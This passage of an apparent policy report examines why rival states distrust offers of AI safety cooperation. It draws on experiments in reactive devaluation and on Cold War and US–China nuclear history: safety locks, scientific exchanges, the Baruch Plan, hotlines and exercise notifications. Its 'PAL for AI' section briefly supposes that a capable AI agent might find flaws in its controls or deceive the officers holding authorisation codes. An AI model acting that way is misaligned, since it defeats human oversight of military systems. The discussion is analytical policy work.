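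Officials also decide in groups, where colleagues could correct one another's errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments on reactive devaluation and two other biases. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals were. Having a leader or more diverse members made little difference.

Groups may also be worse at learning from costly signals. In a 2025 experiment published as *Diplomacy by Committee*, Carly Wayne and colleagues, including Kertzer, asked individuals and groups to judge how determined an adversary was. Groups started with higher estimates and revised them less when given new information. The experiment tested signals of determination, so the result may not apply to signals of peaceful intent. If it does, a government that halts a training run to reassure a rival may need to do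 more than Kydd's calculations suggest, because a committee will be interpreting the signal.

In a 2018 experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, costly signals changed how members of the Israeli parliament judged an adversary's resolve. The size of the change depended much more on each member's general outlook on foreign policy than on military or political experience, so the same gesture could convince one minister but not another.

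Having time to think may also help. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment on time pressure with a survey, an analysis of documents written by American officials during the Cold War and a study of Reagan. They found that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they think quickly and intuitively, and lean towards diplomacy when they think carefully. An offer on AI safety would therefore stand a better chance before a crisis than during one.

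### Evidence on AI, and an experiment that would add to it

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organization, surveyed about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 and found that 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. People who favour such rules at home can still reject a Chinese proposal to adopt them jointly. The reactive devaluation experiments give reason to expect that some would, so polls about safety cooperation in the abstract probably overstate support for an actual offer from the rival.

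Officials might underestimate how much cooperation their voters would accept. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), by Kertzer and colleagues, compared 4,852 foreign policy professionals with 13,687 members of the American public on 24 questions asked between 2004 and 2024. The professionals consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. They also underestimated how much an international organization's support would sway the public.

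Exercises with human players come closer to real negotiation. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Players acting as governments and companies repeatedly reached international agreements, but these often proved fragile. The paper relies on the organizers' observations, and they did not vary the offers systematically, so it can't show which terms made an agreement acceptable. In another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame on a fictional US–China crisis with 214 national security experts. They measured how far teams escalated, so the results don't show how teams would receive an offer of help.

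None of these studies tested how people respond to the same AI safety offer when it is attributed to different sources. A direct test would repeat the San Francisco experiment in both countries. Researchers could write one proposal for each of the four suspicions, such as a two-year cap on the size of training runs to test the fear of a frozen lead. They would attribute each proposal at random to the respondent's own government, the rival or a group of independent scientists. They would need roughly 390 people for each combination of proposal and source, or about 4,700 in each country, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 40 per cent.

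Some respondents would also read independent experts' assessment of how the proposal would affect each side's military strength. If the rival's name then no longer affected respondents' judgments, people had been using it to guess at hidden effects, and a trusted technical review could relieve their suspicion. The review would not be enough if the name still made a difference. Other respondents would learn that the rival had already halted a large training run and that outsiders had confirmed it. This would test whether a costly signal reduces suspicion more than an explanation does.

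A survey would still not show whether people's suspicion was correct. Researchers could test this in an exercise where one team of current or former officials makes an offer and another decides how to respond. The proposing team would receive secret instructions either to seek mutual restraint or to exploit the other side. Because the researchers would know the true motive, they could count how often recipients rejected sincere offers and accepted dishonest ones. They could then repeat the exercise with inspections, or with a first step that requires the proposing team to give something up, to see whether these measures reduced both kinds of error or merely made recipients more trusting.

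## Historical cases: sharing nuclear safety technology with a rival

During the Cold War, the United States developed devices to stop its nuclear weapons from detonating by accident or without authorization. It shared some of this technology with the Soviet Union and later with Russia, but withheld it from China and Pakistan. These decisions resemble an offer of AI safety help more closely than any laboratory game does, because officials had to choose what to reveal to a state their country might later fight.

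### Locks and sensors

A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone, including thieves and rogue officers, from using a nuclear weapon without an authorising code. The earliest versions were little more than combination locks. Later ones are built deep inside the weapon, interrupt the circuits that arm it, and can disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

An *environmental sensing device* protects mainly against accidents. It keeps the weapon from arming until sensors detect the conditions of a real delivery in the right order. In a missile warhead, these might be the acceleration of launch and then the deceleration of re-entry. A warhead that falls off a lorry or sits in a burning aircraft goes through neither.

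A state has good reason to want its enemy's nuclear weapons to have devices that prevent unauthorized or accidental detonation. A stolen Soviet warhead could have destroyed an American city, and a Soviet officer acting alone could have started a war that neither government wanted. Soviet commanders might have mistaken even an accident on Soviet soil for the start of an attack.

Safer weapons can also be easier to use. A government that trusts the locks on its warheads may spread the warheads among more units and keep them ready to fire. This resembles the risk compensation in Stafford and colleagues' model. Analysts generally believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft, and good locks might have made it more comfortable keeping the weapons assembled.

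### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared four American decisions about whether to share nuclear safety technology. He used archival documents and interviews to reconstruct each decision, and weighed his explanation against others. He found that American decision-makers thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the drawbacks in all four cases, so that judgment can't explain why they shared the technology in only two. Ding argues that sharing complex devices requires trust that engineers on the two sides have already built.

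| Recipient | Technology | Trust between engineers beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Shared |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Not enough | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Not enough | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Built through joint work | Shared |

A state can share a basic safety technology with a rival by explaining little more than the idea. In December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described permissive action links (PALs), which lock nuclear weapons against unauthorized use, in a public speech in Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. Soviet engineers could then design their own lock without using American parts or letting Americans see a Soviet warhead.

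A complex safety device has to fit the particular warhead it protects, so engineers who give advice may reveal how their own weapons work, and the recipients may have to describe theirs. This is close to the transparency–security trade-off, except that help rather than inspection exposes the secrets. Much of the necessary knowledge is also practical, and people pass it on by working together. Engineers who already know each other can better judge what is safe to discuss.

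A recipient may also fear that the device has a hidden purpose. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a secret "kill switch". Pakistan accepted other American help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Its fear about the locks was reasonable, because a PAL is designed to stop a weapon from working and its supplier would know best how to use it that way. A lock that Pakistan's own engineers built from a general description would have carried much less of this risk.

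Siegfried Hecker recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that joint work on basic science helped American and Russian scientists move on to more sensitive subjects. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, first visited the Russian weapons institutes in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange unclassified technical information on the safety and security of warheads. The Russian economy was in chaos at the time, so both sides could see the danger of leaving weapons and the people who looked after them without support.

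### The exchanges with China

Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help well before the period Ding studied. In 1982 they let Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visit their test site at Lop Nur, and gave him a request for PAL technology to take home. The Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty's ban on helping others to make nuclear weapons concerns countries that had not tested one before 1967, and China had tested one in 1964.

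These early visits also gave the United States useful intelligence. Agnew told his hosts that he was interested in geology and took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyse. In 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites, and three of them had links to foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker's co-author Yanliang Pan writes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that what visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. Chinese suspicion that the visitors were gathering intelligence would have been justified, although China had invited them and evidently thought the contact worth the risk.

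Hecker's own aim in 1994 was to reduce nuclear dangers. He had seen how poorly Russia guarded its nuclear material and wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At a civilian institute in Beijing that March, he found safety and security practices were lax or non-existent. He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied more on careful handling of its warheads than on safe design. The warheads apparently lacked *one-point safety*, which prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point. They apparently also lacked insensitive explosives, which are much harder to set off by accident.

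That October, Hecker and four colleagues visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which develops China's warheads. Their hosts listed eight possible areas of collaboration:

- environmental strategy
- accelerators
- lasers and fusion
- shock waves and materials
- computational physics
- neutron scattering
- nonproliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear material
- the commercial use of laboratory technology

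The Chinese scientists were also particularly interested in weapon safety. Hecker advised Washington to start with joint work on basic science, which he thought was the best way to build trust, and to cooperate as well on civilian uses of defence research, nonproliferation and warhead safety.

Hecker did not know that CAEP tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week. According to Hui Zhang's 2025 history of the Chinese programme, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated the main principles of a second generation of warheads, which later made it possible to put several on one missile. The hosts' interest in safety may well have been sincere, since China tested insensitive explosives in 1996. But they were also improving weapons meant partly to deter the United States, so the two countries' interests did conflict.

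The US government approved a much narrower programme than Hecker wanted. The State Department at first limited it to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised the work. Hecker writes that most officials in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating how to guard and account for nuclear material. The agreed topics did not include warhead safety, although the contacts led to some early discussion of it.

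### The Cox Report and the Wen Ho Lee case

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on American warheads, including the W-88, which is carried on submarine-launched missiles. Three years later, a U.S. House committee under Christopher Cox was investigating whether satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

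In March 1999 the *New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, whom officials named as Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American. Prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an easily accessible computer, but not with giving it to China. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement by arguing that his release would gravely threaten the nuclear balance. Lee pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. In September 2000 the *Times* acknowledged failings in its coverage. Hecker, however, thinks the single count understated "egregious" security violations over many years.

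The Cox committee had a better case than the collapse of Lee's prosecution suggests. It had asked for an official damage assessment (Carnegie Endowment, 1999), and the intelligence agencies confirmed an important part of the committee's findings. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, reported that espionage had given China classified information that "probably accelerated" its development of future weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2000). The agencies' *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* traced an ambitious Chinese effort to collect American weapons technology, including from the national laboratories, back to at least the late 1970s. Chinese delegations began visiting Los Alamos at about that time.

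Nobody could say how the information had leaked. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that China might have acquired secret documents, or that American scientists might have accidentally revealed something at conferences. This uncertainty strengthens the argument for restricting contact. If a scientist can reveal a secret while discussing a shared technical problem, officials who can't tell which conversations caused the leak have reason to limit all of them.

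Some of Hecker's evidence also supports Cox's side. Hecker thinks China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted any particular secret, because that knowledge would stay useful for longer. CAEP later rebuilt itself as a modern scientific laboratory, apparently on the American model. If Hecker is right, legal exchanges can strengthen a rival's weapons programme, and catching spies would not prevent that.

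The committee's largest claims rested on much weaker evidence. Its report said the stolen information put China's design knowledge "on a par with our own". John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, called this "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). In a critique, the Arms Control Association traced the case mainly to a reference to the W-88 in one classified Chinese document. According to an encyclopedia article on the *Cox Report*, the CIA believed Chinese intelligence had told the informant to hand over his documents, a move nobody has fully explained.

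The intelligence agencies thought China had probably used American information to guide its own designs rather than to copy warheads. They saw no evidence that China had yet used stolen information to modernise the missiles it had in service. An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed their assessment (CIA, *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*, 1999). Hecker writes that the panel wanted a separate study of the laboratory contacts, because those contacts could help with safety and nonproliferation even while the United States protected its secrets.

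No published evidence shows that the exchange programme of the 1990s leaked warhead designs. The committee dated the alleged W-88 theft to between 1984 and 1992, before the programme began, but this does not rule out a leak through the informal visits of the 1980s. Hecker says the accusations of espionage at Los Alamos remain unproven, and that public information does not show how much the W-88 material helped China. He led the laboratory and promoted the exchanges, so he has a stake in the question. Stanford scholars Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) criticised the facts and reasoning in the committee's report.

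### What stopped and what survived

China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the Cox Report. When the Bush administration tried to revive the exchanges in 2003, General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons development, wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get his colleagues to accept "legal", but not "beneficial". Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration affirmed both points in writing, although both presidents favoured renewing the exchanges.

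The American accusations behind Qian's demand had hurt him and his colleagues personally. Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker that Chinese media had widely repeated the accusations and that many people in China believed them. Even friends and relatives of the country's weapons pioneers now thought the pioneers owed their success to stolen secrets. Accusations intended for an American audience had therefore discredited the Chinese officials most willing to cooperate.

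Ending the American exchanges with China stopped early discussions of warhead safety and of how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The United States also lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons complex. China's weapons scientists were not isolated, because they could still work with Russia. Hecker's review of Russian sources suggests that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes have cooperated since the early 1990s, mainly on science relevant to weapons rather than on safety and security.

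Civilian cooperation recovered, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The two countries also agreed to convert small Chinese-built research reactors abroad to run without weapons-grade uranium. *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress, 2020) describes conversions in Ghana in 2017 and Nigeria in 2018. The United States paid $1.7 million and built a test facility in China, while China paid to convert the reactors it had supplied. Both governments wanted to keep bomb material away from terrorists, and neither had to discuss its own warheads.

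The largest joint project was a nuclear security training centre in Fangshan, near Beijing. Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao agreed to it in 2011, and it opened in 2016. Simon Thorpe of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, writes that the centre trains people from across the Asia-Pacific region to test security equipment, detect intruders, respond to attacks and stop smuggling. Hecker believes that this kind of cooperation also improved security at China's military sites, but American specialists had lost the direct contacts they needed to confirm this.

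The wider rivalry affected even civilian work. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China because of concerns about theft and military use. These concerns had some basis. Pan notes that, according to the US Justice Department, Chinese hackers broke into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of technology.

According to NTI (2026), strategic competition had "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security by July 2026. Experts from both countries still met unofficially at the Fangshan centre that month. Their agenda included the use of AI to protect nuclear sites, and Thorpe reports that they agreed humans should remain involved whenever nuclear facilities use AI to make decisions. NTI helped to organise the meeting, so its favourable view of the talks is unsurprising.

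### How well trust between engineers explains the decisions

Ding's explanation fits the Soviet case well. American officials were willing to describe a simple lock to their main enemy soon after a crisis that could have ended in nuclear war. Soviet engineers could do the rest of the work themselves, so the Americans did not need close ties with them.

The Chinese case gives his theory more mixed support. By late 1994 scientists on both sides knew each other and wanted to discuss warhead safety, but the US government kept the subject out of the programme. The scientists' relationships may still have been too new for work on complex devices, and Hecker hoped that narrower projects would strengthen them. But officials' fears of espionage also stopped trust from developing. The lack of trust was therefore both a cause and partly a result of American policy.

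Hecker's account also complicates Ding's finding that American decision-makers thought the benefits of sharing outweighed the drawbacks. Charles Curtis, the Energy Department official who championed the exchanges, did think so, but much of the government was unconvinced, so the finding depends partly on which officials count as the decision-makers.

A fear of encouraging proliferation explains the Pakistani case better than the Chinese one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state, so helping to improve its warheads would have raised a legal problem. Other countries could also have concluded that they would get American help once they had built a bomb. These objections applied much less to China, which the treaty does recognise. But officials did worry that China might pass technology on to Pakistan, and a lock built into a warhead could also reveal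 something about the warhead.

Domestic politics better explains why the exchanges with China stayed closed than why their scope was narrow in 1994. American officials might have accepted the practical case for resuming them, but they would not sign a statement that could look like a rejection of the Cox Report. On the Chinese side, Qian would not resume the exchanges without such a statement.

Russia and China also differed in how much they could learn from the United States. Before the 1996 test ban, the United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China only about 45. Hecker says the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, while China would have had more to learn. An American official could therefore have supported the Russian exchange simply because Russia had little to gain militarily from it. It is hard to separate this explanation from Ding's using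 his four cases, because Russia, the rival whose engineers had the closest ties to American engineers, was also the one least likely to gain new capability.

### A "PAL for AI"

People who hope for similar cooperation on AI sometimes propose looking for a "PAL for AI", a safeguard that one state could share with its rival without making the rival's systems more powerful. For example, a military AI agent might be unable to send commands to a power grid until two officers had entered separate codes on a device the agent could not control. American engineers could describe this arrangement in public, and Chinese engineers could build their own version.

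Such a proposal would avoid several of the suspicions that safety offers arouse. It would not freeze anyone's lead or require anyone to rely on a promise. China would not need to install American code, so it would have little reason to fear a backdoor. The United States would benefit if China used the safeguard, even without inspectors to check. Chinese leaders would also have their own reasons to prevent subordinates from launching an attack without permission. But describing a simple lock requires little sacrifice, so it would be weak evidence of the proposer's peaceful intentions.

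The comparison works less well for safeguards inside the AI model. Methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably resemble a complex warhead device, because engineers may need to know a lot about the system they are protecting. Sharing some of these methods could also strengthen the rival's armed forces.

Nuclear warheads are also much easier to lock than AI. Unlike a warhead, a capable AI agent might find a flaw in its controls or deceive the people who hold the codes. Anyone who steals a warhead still has to defeat its PAL, but someone who copies a model may be able to run it without the original safeguards. Governments keep their warheads under military guard, whereas private companies build many of the most capable AI systems and sell access to them.

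States could also share ways of looking for failures instead of a device. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) calls for nuclear-armed states to review their own safeguards regularly and to be more open about how they keep their weapons safe and secure. Two governments could do something similar with military AI, each reviewing its own systems privately and then telling the other which kinds of failure it had tested for, such as an agent ignoring an order to stop. The rival would learn what to check in its own systems without learning which weaknesses the other side had found.

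## Historical cases: hotlines, notifications and offers of restraint

The United States gave up little by describing a warhead lock in a speech, and the speech committed the Soviet Union to nothing. The United States also made two much larger offers, to put atomic energy under international control and to share a defence against missiles, but Soviet leaders trusted neither. The two governments had more success with modest arrangements for talking in a crisis, keeping warships apart and announcing military exercises in advance. The United States and China have since set up similar arrangements, with less success.

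### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a way to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, wanted an international authority to run all nuclear activities that could threaten world security and to license or inspect the rest. He based his plan on a State Department report, but added swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). He also insisted on starting with a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would surrender their bombs only in the last stage.

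The plan aroused three of the four suspicions. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, condemned it as a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The survey would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States revealed anything comparable. Washington could then have walked away, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, observed that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Baruch, he said, was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

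These suspicions were well founded. A map of Soviet mines and laboratories could also have been used to choose targets, and several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

The Soviet counterproposal had the same fault, but it put the risk on the United States. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed destroying all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The United States would have given up its advantage at the start and then had to rely on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violators.

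Better terms might not have saved the negotiations. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By mid-1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find, the American administration was also negotiating only for propaganda. Many officials in Washington felt little urgency because they expected the American monopoly to last for many years. In December ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could go no further because of Moscow's veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

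Soviet leaders were therefore right about the terms, and Americans who expected Stalin to refuse any terms were probably right too. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have produced an agreement. Any monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its survival. But they caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

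### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

At their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, President Reagan reminded Mikhail Gorbachev of the 1946 proposal, which Molotov had denounced as a trick. Reagan remembered it as an act of generosity. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said the United States could have dictated to the whole world when it alone had the bomb, but had offered to hand its weapons over to international control.

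Reagan was trying to persuade Gorbachev to accept the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a US programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Gorbachev had objected that such defences could support a first strike. Reagan replied that this danger would disappear if both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of the defence.

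Gorbachev said he could not take the idea of sharing seriously, because the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Handing over high technology, he said, would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not benefit from it.

The Soviets mainly feared that an agreement would bind only the side that kept its word. They would have scrapped their missiles while American testing continued, and would have received their share of the missile defence only if later presidents honoured the promise. Georgy Arbatov, a member of the Soviet delegation, told the American negotiators that their position required "an exceptional level of trust".

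Savranskaya and Blanton (2006), in *The Reykjavik File*, consider Reagan's offer apparently sincere, but think the American military and foreign policy establishment would probably have fought hard against delivering on it. Poindexter, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, gave Reagan criteria for judging ways to share the benefits. One was consistency with American technology-transfer policy, the same obstacle Gorbachev had in mind. CIA analysts were more hopeful. According to Physics Today's *Revisiting the British reaction to Reagan's Star Wars*, they argued in 1986 that the two sides could share the technology without compromising either's perceived advantages, and proposed command centres with both NATO and Soviet staff.

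Gorbachev was probably wrong to doubt Reagan's sincerity, but right to doubt that the US government would follow through. Savranskaya and Blanton suggest that he could have accepted the offer anyway, which would have put pressure on Washington to deliver. Washington, for its part, could have first relaxed its controls on some ordinary machinery, such as the milk-factory equipment Gorbachev complained about. That would have given Soviet leaders a reason to believe its promise about more advanced technology.

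### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. The "hotline" was a teletype link, not a telephone. Its cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Each side wrote in its own language, so leaders had a text to think over and did not depend on an interpreter working at speed.

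Moscow and Washington exchanged about twenty messages over the hotline during the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin that American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders with ships in the Mediterranean might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

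A hotline does not prevent its users from lying. In December 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied to President Carter over the hotline that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops into the country. Carter publicly rejected this as untrue.

American and Soviet crews also created dangers at sea by shadowing each other at close range, aiming guns at each other and flying low over each other's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. By a commonly cited estimate, there were more than a hundred serious incidents a year in the late 1960s.

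Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet ships had to keep well clear of each other and use agreed signals. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each navy normally had to give three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints, largely out of public view. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships. It also left out submerged submarines, so neither side had to reveal where its submarines were.

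John Lehman, the American navy secretary and a critic of the Soviet Union, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The evidence is too weak to show how much of the fall was due to the agreement. Its rules could prevent accidents, but they did not stop two Soviet warships from deliberately bumping the American ships *Yorktown* and *Caron* in February 1988, after the American ships entered waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed.

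### Advance notice of manoeuvres

An army gathering for an exercise can look like one preparing to invade, and sometimes it is. The Soviet-led Warsaw Pact held exercises in Czechoslovakia shortly before invading the country in 1968. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, adopted rules on notifying one another of military exercises. They agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm in 1986.

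| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| **Land exercises that require notice** | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Length of notice** | 21 days | 42 days, and more than a year above 75,000 troops |
| **Foreign observers** | The host may invite them | The host must invite them if at least 17,000 troops take part |
| **Inspections** | None | On demand, up to three a year in each country |
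| **Soviet territory covered** | 250 km from its European frontiers | Everything west of the Urals |

The Soviet Union exposed the weakness of the Helsinki rules in September 1981, when the Solidarity movement was challenging communist rule in Poland. The Soviets gave notice of a huge exercise called Zapad-81 but omitted the number of troops, and other states had no right to go and count them.

Under the Stockholm rules, a suspicious state could demand an inspection and the host could not refuse. Up to four inspectors could enter within 36 hours of the request and stay for 48 hours. They could survey the exercise from the ground or the air, but had no right to enter military installations, vehicles or other sensitive places. This eased the transparency–security trade-off, because inspectors could check whether an exercise matched its description without learning how the tanks worked. Marshal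 Sergei Akhromeyev, the general staff chief who had warned the Politburo about inspections, travelled to Stockholm in August 1986 to announce that Moscow would accept them. A year later, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

### Gorbachev's unilateral cuts

Like other confidence-building measures, these rules revealed little about Soviet intentions. Gorbachev also tried to show his intentions through restraint. In August 1985 he halted Soviet nuclear tests for eighteen months, while the United States continued testing. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda from a country that had just finished a series of tests. The halt was weak evidence of his intentions, because a state with hostile plans could have done the same.

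He went much further on 7 December 1988, when he told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, roughly a tenth, within two years, whatever the West did. It would remove 10,000 tanks from its forces west of the Urals. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband, and units trained to force river crossings would also withdraw.

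NATO had recently counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and 16,400 of its own. The cut would leave the Warsaw Pact with about two and a half times as many tanks as NATO, but with less ability to launch a surprise attack. A government planning an invasion would have lost more from the cut than one concerned with defence.

The announcement surprised Washington. Douglas MacEachin, who directed the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told senators that if his office had predicted such a large cut a week earlier, people would have called it crazy. Yet the incoming Bush administration was slow to change its view. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and Gorbachev might be using a peace offensive to make trouble within the Western alliance. In September, after a policy review that took months, Bush signed a directive saying that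 a new era might have begun, but that the Soviet Union still had to demonstrate it. That autumn Gorbachev let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops, which was harder to explain as a manoeuvre.

Sceptics could attribute the cuts to economic weakness. A government that can no longer afford its army may reduce it whether or not it has become peaceful, and may rebuild it when the economy recovers. The cuts are therefore weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions than they first appear. They still made Western Europe safer, because their military effect did not depend on his motive.

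### The Able Archer war scare

In November 1983, Soviet officers may have mistaken the NATO exercise Able Archer 83 for preparations to attack. NATO was rehearsing the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Relations were already very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, saw signs of this and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

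Intelligence reviews and historians disagree about how close this came to war. An American intelligence estimate in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, and thought the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles used Warsaw Pact archives in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) to argue that accounts of a near-catastrophe are a myth. The aircraft alert does not settle the matter, since a cautious commander might order an alert without expecting an attack. Nobody has produced a record showing that the Politburo feared an attack that week.

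The Helsinki rules gave no protection during Able Archer because they applied to large numbers of troops in the field, and the exercise mainly involved headquarters staff sending messages. A notification rule for AI could have the same gap if it were based on the number of data centres or chips and the alarming activity was a software test.

That month, Reagan wrote in his diary that Soviet leaders seemed so afraid of an attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. But the scare did not lead directly to new agreements. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) doubts that Able Archer or other Cold War false alarms made governments much more willing to negotiate, although he thinks the Cuban missile crisis did.

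### Unanswered calls to Beijing

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. In 1998 the two countries had set up a direct line between their presidents and a forum for discussing safety at sea. But by American accounts, the US embassy could not get Chinese officials to respond to its calls for some twelve hours after the collision.

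The defence ministries opened their own telephone link in 2008, but it did no better in the next crisis over an aircraft. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, which Washington said was for spying and Beijing said was for weather research. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused the call and later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

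Weisiger suggests that China can show resolve by ignoring a hotline, and that the signal is clearer the more Americans emphasize the hotline's importance. Chinese officers may also lack permission to say anything until the party leadership has agreed on a position. China's objection to American patrols near its coast may be another reason. According to American officials, Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage speeding. On that view, a reliable hotline would make the patrols safer for the United States and therefore more frequent. A similar calculation could affect the AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026.

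### Did these measures create trust or follow it?

Shared fear of an accidental war was enough for the Soviet Union and the United States to set up a hotline without trusting each other. It opened ten months after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, when neither had reason to think the other had become friendly.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at a friendly summit, in the same week as SALT I. But the agreement doesn't seem to have depended on good relations, because the two navies kept using it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and throughout the early 1980s. It didn't stop relations from getting worse, so there is little sign that a decade of safer encounters at sea had taught the two governments to trust each other.

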